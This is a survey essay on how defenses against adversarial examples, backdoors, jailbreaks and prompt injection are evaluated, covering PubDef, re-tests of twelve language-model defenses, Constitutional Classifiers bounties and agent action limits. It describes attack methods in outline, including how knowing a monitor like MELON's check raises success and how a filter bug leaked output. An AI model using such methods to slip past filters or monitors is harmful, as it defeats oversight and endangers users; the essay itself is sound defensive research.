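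Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked which parts of each system outsiders can access, such as its training data, inputs and outputs. Researchers had often assumed too much access, including far more queries than real systems allow. Yet each of the six attack types the survey covered, including adversarial examples, was possible against some of the systems. The survey does not show that attackers actually carry out these attacks.

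The right threat model also varies by field. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns machine-learning models that detect intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders can't see these models' gradients, the software isn't built to answer their queries, and the measurements it uses constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper considers most defenses against gradient attacks in this field too demanding of resources for the protection they give. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a model installed on customers' phones, where an attacker can get access to the gradients.

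### The comparison with cryptography

People who defend the white-box assumption usually appeal to cryptography. Secrets about a design tend to leak, and a system that depends on them fails when they do. Attackers also sometimes have access to the model. In 2016 Liang and colleagues reverse-engineered the filter Google used to detect phishing pages and then evaded it.

Cryptographers also seem to have made faster progress by assuming that the attacker knows the design. The United States government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) through an open competition in which rival teams published their ciphers and tried to break one another's. In his 2022 talk, Carlini used AES to argue that difficulty alone couldn't explain the poor state of defenses. He said that cryptographers had arrived at a "basically perfect" cipher in under six years, while after more than six years researchers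 in adversarial machine learning were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

The comparison works well for adaptive attacks, as Carlini's example of the shifted alphabet showed. It works less well for the white-box assumption, because Kerckhoffs' principle lets the defender keep a key secret. An attacker who knows exactly how AES works still can't read the messages without the key. A white-box attacker gets the network's weights, which usually leaves the defender with nothing secret to serve as a key.

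Keeping a network's weights secret hinders attackers somewhat, but the weights make a poor key because they do badly on both conditions that the 2019 guidelines set for a secret. Retraining a large network is expensive, and many adversarial examples for the old network would probably still fool the new one. Attackers can also copy a model's behavior by sending it many inputs and recording the answers.

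The analogy with cryptography has other problems. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and each additional bit doubles the work of trying them all while adding almost no computation for the user. Nobody has found a comparable way to strengthen image classifiers, and making them more robust has required far more data and computation. Cryptographers can also design a function for its security, whereas a classifier has to match people's judgments about what a picture shows, which nobody can write down exactly.

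Cryptographers also expect more protection than machine learning researchers do. The best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard misclassifies more than a quarter of images under attack. Nobody would use a cipher that exposed a quarter of all messages, so a reviewer who applied that standard to defenses would have to reject all of them, including adversarial training.

Cryptographers also study weaker attackers. They distinguish an attacker who only intercepts encrypted messages from one who can have messages of their choice encrypted, and they state which of these a cipher resists. The NeurIPS reviewer was asking for the same practice. The example of cryptography supports attacking every defense with full knowledge of its design and stating exactly what else the attacker knows or can do. It gives much weaker support to the idea that every defense must survive an attacker with every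 possible capability.

### A defense against borrowed attacks

Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner, who had helped break the random-transformation defense BaRT, later proposed a defense with a deliberately narrow threat model. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who downloads public models for the same task, uses a known method to build adversarial examples against one of them, and submits the results to the target. This attacker can't see the target's weights, train a network, or send a long series of queries.

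Sitawarin and colleagues decided which attacks their defense must withstand by asking which ones other precautions already stop. Keeping the weights secret blocks white-box attacks, and monitoring can catch repeated queries. Transfer attacks get past both, so the model itself has to resist them. The researchers compare these layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others.

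The attacker then has a finite menu: s public models times a attack methods. In a small trial with four public models and one method, PGD, the researchers first trained four separate networks, one against each source of attacks. If attacker and defender both choose from their options in the best proportions, the defender averages 73.0 percent accuracy. A single network trained against all four sources did much better, with between 90.4 and 96.3 percent against each. The training loss for such a network is

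L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y),

where x is the original image, xᵢ is the version made with attack i, and πᵢ is that attack's weight. In most cases it worked as well, or better, to pick one attack at random at each step.

This resembles adversarial training, except that the adversarial examples come from fixed public models. The trainer can make them all in advance, so 50 passes through the data take about half as long as ordinary adversarial training. The full version used only three or four public models, chosen for their different training methods. The CIFAR-10 version used one ordinary model, one trained to resist image corruption such as noise, and two adversarially trained models, one for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2 perturbations.

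For the main test, the researchers combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods to produce 264 attacks. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under the most successful of these attacks.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model of the same design | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
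| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

The first row shows that secret weights alone do little to protect a model. The attacker never saw the undefended network but still reduced its accuracy to zero. PubDef was about 12 to 27 points more accurate under attack than the best earlier defense, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most about five points.

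PubDef also resisted attacks it hadn't been trained against. Moving from the three or four attacks used in training to all 264 lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. But the choice of public models mattered a lot. Accuracy fell by 28.5 points without the ℓ2-trained model and by 31.7 without the one trained on corrupted images.

The PubDef paper's evaluation was only partly adaptive. It assumed that the attacker knew the defense and would choose the best of the 264 attacks, but choosing among existing attacks isn't the same as designing a new one. The paper also tried attacking several public models at once, which worked less well and left 91.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. It deferred more sophisticated combinations to later work. An attacker who knew which kinds of model PubDef had trained on might look for perturbations that those models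 don't produce. A better attack could therefore lower the 88.6 percent accuracy even within the narrow threat model.

PubDef is weak outside that threat model, as Sitawarin and colleagues reported themselves. White-box PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. A black-box attack with 1,000 queries per image reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for the adversarially trained model. The researchers then added random noise to the inputs, an existing defense against such attacks, which raised PubDef to 79.8 percent and the adversarially trained model to 78.9. An ordinary network with the same noise kept 66.2 percent, so most of PubDef's accuracy under this attack came from the noise. They tested the noise defense using its original designers' procedure, and an attacker who knew about the noise might do better by averaging several of the model's answers.

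The weakest assumption is probably that the attacker can't train a network. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that someone with enough money could collect images, have people or the target model label them, and train a private substitute. Tasks with two dozen public models often have suitable public training data too. The assumption seems safer for specialized systems with private data, but there may be few public models from which to transfer attacks to those systems.

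Sitawarin and colleagues presented PubDef, a new empirical defense, at ICLR in 2024. This leading machine-learning conference accepted the work even though they reported that a white-box attack defeats the defense completely. One acceptance four years after Carlini's complaint can't show how reviewers behaved in 2020. PubDef's gains were also large, so its acceptance doesn't show whether a defense with an equally narrow threat model but a modest improvement would have been accepted.

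## What happened where adaptive evaluation was less common

If strict evaluation held back good defenses against adversarial examples, research areas with looser norms should have produced more new defenses, including some that held up. Two later bodies of research allow a rough comparison.

Adaptive evaluation was less common in research on backdoors and on language models. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Language models face two main threats. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives harmful information its developers trained it to withhold. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and the model follows them instead of the user's.

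### Backdoor defenses

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. The conference papers break down by year as follows.

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (incomplete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 24 | 51 | 48 | 36 |

About 58 percent of the backdoor defenses in the review considered an adaptive attacker (55 percent at AI conferences and 67 percent at security conferences). Tramèr and colleagues had found that nearly all image defenses came with an adaptive attack by 2020, so the norm for backdoors was weaker but far from absent. However, the review's introduction says that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know about them, which is hard to reconcile with the 58 percent figure unless many papers considered such an attacker without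 seriously testing one.

The rise from 3 papers in 2020 to 51 in 2023 is weak evidence that a looser norm lets a field grow. The best-known early backdoor attacks date from 2017, so the count would have started near zero under any norm. Hundreds of papers on adversarial examples also appeared while researchers were adopting the adaptive-attack standard.

A comparison within the backdoor literature would be more informative. Security conferences, where adaptive attacks were more common, published only 48 of the 181 papers in the table, but they also publish less machine-learning research in general. Abad and colleagues recorded each paper's year, venue and use of adaptive attacks, so researchers could check whether defenses became scarcer where adaptive testing became more common.

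Sixteen of the defenses were also re-tested against five common attacks. A good backdoor defense has to stop the trigger from working and keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs. On handwritten digits, two defenses consistently did both. On ImageNet, only Metasift did. It tries to pick out clean training data before training starts, and it held attack success to about 1 percent while keeping accuracy at roughly 66 to 80 percent. The other defenses either left the backdoor working or badly reduced the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift reduced accuracy to below 10 percent against one of the attacks.

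The five existing attacks weren't designed against these defenses, so the failures are weak evidence about adaptive attacks. They point to a more basic problem with how the defenses were tested, since more than 73 percent of the papers had used handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 and only about 20 percent had used ImageNet.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four kinds of attacker and chose whichever seemed most likely to succeed against each defense:

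- gradient attacks, adapted from images to text;
- reinforcement learning, which trains one language model to write prompts that defeat another;
- search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most successful prompts so far;
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest.

| Approach | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the prompt more carefully | Spotlighting | over 95% |
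| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | Protect AI | over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | over 90% |
| | Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hiding a check from the attacker | Data Sentinel | over 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2 percent. The defenses faced different tests, so the figures in the table can't be used to rank them. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which it performed instead of the user's.

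Knowing how a defense works can help an attacker. The MELON defense runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. The search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check and 95 percent of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues wrote that adaptive evaluation of language-model defenses was "strictly worse" than in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. Many designers tested only against fixed collections of old malicious prompts, and others ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to their defense. Their comparison is hard to accept literally, since adaptive attacks were also nearly absent from the image-defense papers examined in 2017. But designers in 2025 could learn from those earlier failures, and some repeated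 them. MetaSecAlign trained on a fixed set of attacks, an approach that had already failed for images. Adversarial training worked there only once researchers generated new attacks at every training step.

Defense papers with weak testing still got into good venues. In 2025, StruQ appeared at USENIX Security and PIGuard at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Chawin Sitawarin, who helped design StruQ, later worked on an attack that broke it.

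The 12 defenses were not a random sample, so their results don't give a failure rate for the field, but other tests found similar weaknesses. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues attacked eight defenses against prompt injection in 2025 and got past each one more than half the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed against an attacker that learned from failed attempts over hundreds of rounds.

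Some designers now run such tests on their own defenses. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense for systems that look up documents before answering a question. An attacker who can add false documents to the collection may control the answer. The defense screens new documents, ranks the retrieved ones by how trustworthy they seem, and has three different language models vote on the answer.

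Mohanty and colleagues' defense cut the success rate of an existing attack from 79 to 1 percent. They then changed only how the false documents were formatted. All 500 that they tested got past the screening, and the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent with no defense. The defense's three models had all read the same false documents, so they tended to give the same wrong answer. Mohanty and colleagues reported this as a negative result, although Carlini had said in 2020 that authors had little reason to report such results.

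### A harder problem or a weaker norm

In the ICML position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the poor results. They argue that researchers moved from image classifiers to language models before solving the simpler problem, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes a wrong label while changing the image by no more than a bound ε. Neither condition transfers to jailbreaks. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and that model makes mistakes and can be fooled. There is also no natural equivalent of ε, because a model should refuse to explain how to build a weapon however the user phrases the question.

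Finding strong attacks on language models is also harder. Text comes in separate units, so an attacker can't nudge a word in the direction of a gradient. One well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to find a string of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words). In a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. Designers of defenses therefore have no equivalent of AutoAttack that they can run overnight.

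Backdoors become harder to study too. Measuring what a planted backdoor did may require training the model again without it, and one training run of a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may not be able to repeat a test.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the position paper, but it discusses several objections. One is that the field is now tackling real security problems, which are inevitably messier than small changes to pixels. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but say that the worst case has barely improved. They recommend that researchers state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or advance scientific understanding, and that work aimed at understanding focus on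 narrow, well-defined problems.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also argues that poorly chosen goals have slowed research, and it proposes much the same remedy. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both *The Attacker Moves Second* and the position paper by Rando and colleagues, so the two are not independent assessments of the field.

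If the position paper is right, the difficulty of the problem could explain both the weak evaluations and the failed defenses. Reviewers can't easily insist on a strong attack when nobody has a reliable way to build one. A comparison with image defenses therefore can't isolate the effect of the norm. Language models also brought commercial pressure and new products to protect, which would have attracted defense papers whatever reviewers demanded. Backdoor research started later, involves attackers with different powers, and had a partial norm of its own.

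Nobody has run a controlled experiment in which reviewers require adaptive attacks for a randomly chosen half of the papers on one threat. But the two literatures do show that many defenses can appear under looser norms without many of them lasting.

### Paying people to attack a product

Companies that need to protect a working product have started to judge defenses by paying people to break them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their defense adds two classifiers, both language models, to the main model. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model produces it and can stop it partway. They trained both classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

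The threat model was limited to universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons. A novice trying to make such a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions in a row, so one leaked answer would help much less.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. Success required answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417 hours). Participants did extract some harmful information, but none got more than six answers with about as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

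One attempt looked successful but relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The bug was in the surrounding software, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

The contestants could probe the finished system and change their approach, as an adaptive attacker should. But Sharma and colleagues withheld some design details from their paper for security reasons, while Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers how the defense works. Rando and colleagues' position paper cites this defense as an example of a complex system that may protect users but that outsiders can't test rigorously.

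The system that people attacked also refused far more requests than later versions. An improved version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation. However, the evidence for its strength came from automated tests rather than human attackers. In those tests, it refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without the classifiers.

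Counts of hours and queries can also overstate how hard people tried. In a later test of this kind, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counted queries only from users the classifiers had refused more than 5 percent of the time, to exclude people who had joined for other purposes.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Other designers assume that a prompt injection will sometimes succeed, so they limit what the model can do afterward. These limits matter most for agents, language models that can act for the user by sending emails or making payments. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the idea to the defense against SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. After trying to recognize malicious text had not worked, programmers stopped the attack by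 fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text.

Progent, one such defense, checks every action against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. CaMeL, which Carlini and Tramèr helped design, makes its plan from the user's request alone and tracks where each piece of data came from, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a payment to the plan.

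*AutoDojo* tested both kinds of defense against an attacker who sees only whether an injection worked and uses a language model to revise it over six rounds. These are the attacker's success rates against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
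| ProtectAI | filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | limits actions, with help from a language model | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without a defense, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4 percent of the time. Progent reduced that to 7.7 percent, and CaMeL was the most effective defense overall. Both also made the agent less useful, and CaMeL reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models tested. Even with no attack, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks completed by an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2 to 45.6 percent.

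Filters did worst when the user left the decisions to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. PIGuard let through 54.2 percent of attacks on such tasks, compared with 17.3 percent when the user spelled out the whole task. Progent and DRIFT let through at most 11 percent on every kind of task, partly because they often limited the agent to reading when a request was vague, which is safe but may keep the agent from finishing the job.

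Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent separately on a small open model. The defense cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack designed to mislead its rule-writing component did no better, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time. The share of tasks completed under the standard attack also fell, from 45.2 to 27.1 percent. The researchers work for a company that builds agent-security tools, and their study has not been peer-reviewed. They acknowledge that they tried only one adaptive template and that it may have been weak.

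Two other 2026 studies show how much a defense's results depend on how it is set up. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, though the agent completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one of the models. *INFUSE* adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to agents that run commands on a computer, and found no clear reduction in successful attacks for nine of ten combinations of model and defense. It used 200 cases for each combination, too few to detect a reduction of a few percentage points, and states that its results apply only to its own adaptations.

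Some attacks may be beyond any defense of this kind. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file that an attacker wrote, the agent is doing what the user asked when it pays. Tracking where the data came from doesn't reveal whether the bill is genuine. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case, and *The LLMbda Calculus* suggests that it is a limit of the whole approach.

A simpler restriction held up well on a narrower task. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets. Ordinary program code checked each answer before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check probably works best when the developer knows exactly what to block, which is rarely the case with harmful advice.

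### What partial protection is worth

In a recent public contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 leading models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). For most attacks, success required making the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. All 13 models failed at least some of the time, so a test of only whether anyone can break a system would not distinguish between them. But the attack success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

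That difference could matter a great deal in practice. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds 8.5 percent of the time needs 8 attempts for a better than even chance of at least one success, while one who succeeds 0.5 percent of the time needs 139. A company that notices repeated attacks might catch the attacker during the longer series. But if attempts are free and go unnoticed, the lower rate only delays the attacker's success.

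Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn and some targets are harder than others. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker in coding tasks. The attacker's success rate was 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63.0 percent after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after a hundred. Some targets evidently withstood many more attempts than the average suggests, but the attacker still succeeded against most of them.

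Dziemian and colleagues note that contestants could see the agent's conversation before attacking, which real attackers seldom can. Gray Swan, the security company that organized the contest, worked with several of the companies whose models it tested. Gray Swan has repeated the contest through 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and AI developers are now sponsoring a larger bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use. New rounds matter because a published set of attacks soon becomes another fixed test.

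Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke all the filters they tested, wrote that filters can usefully stop unsophisticated attackers. How much a filter helps depends on the attacker. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28 percent when the attacker could see only whether an injection had worked. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, on a different model, the attacker could also see the filter's confidence score, and 71 percent got through. A customer told only about the fixed attacks would badly overestimate PIGuard's protection, but just calling it "broken" would hide the fact that it stopped those attacks.
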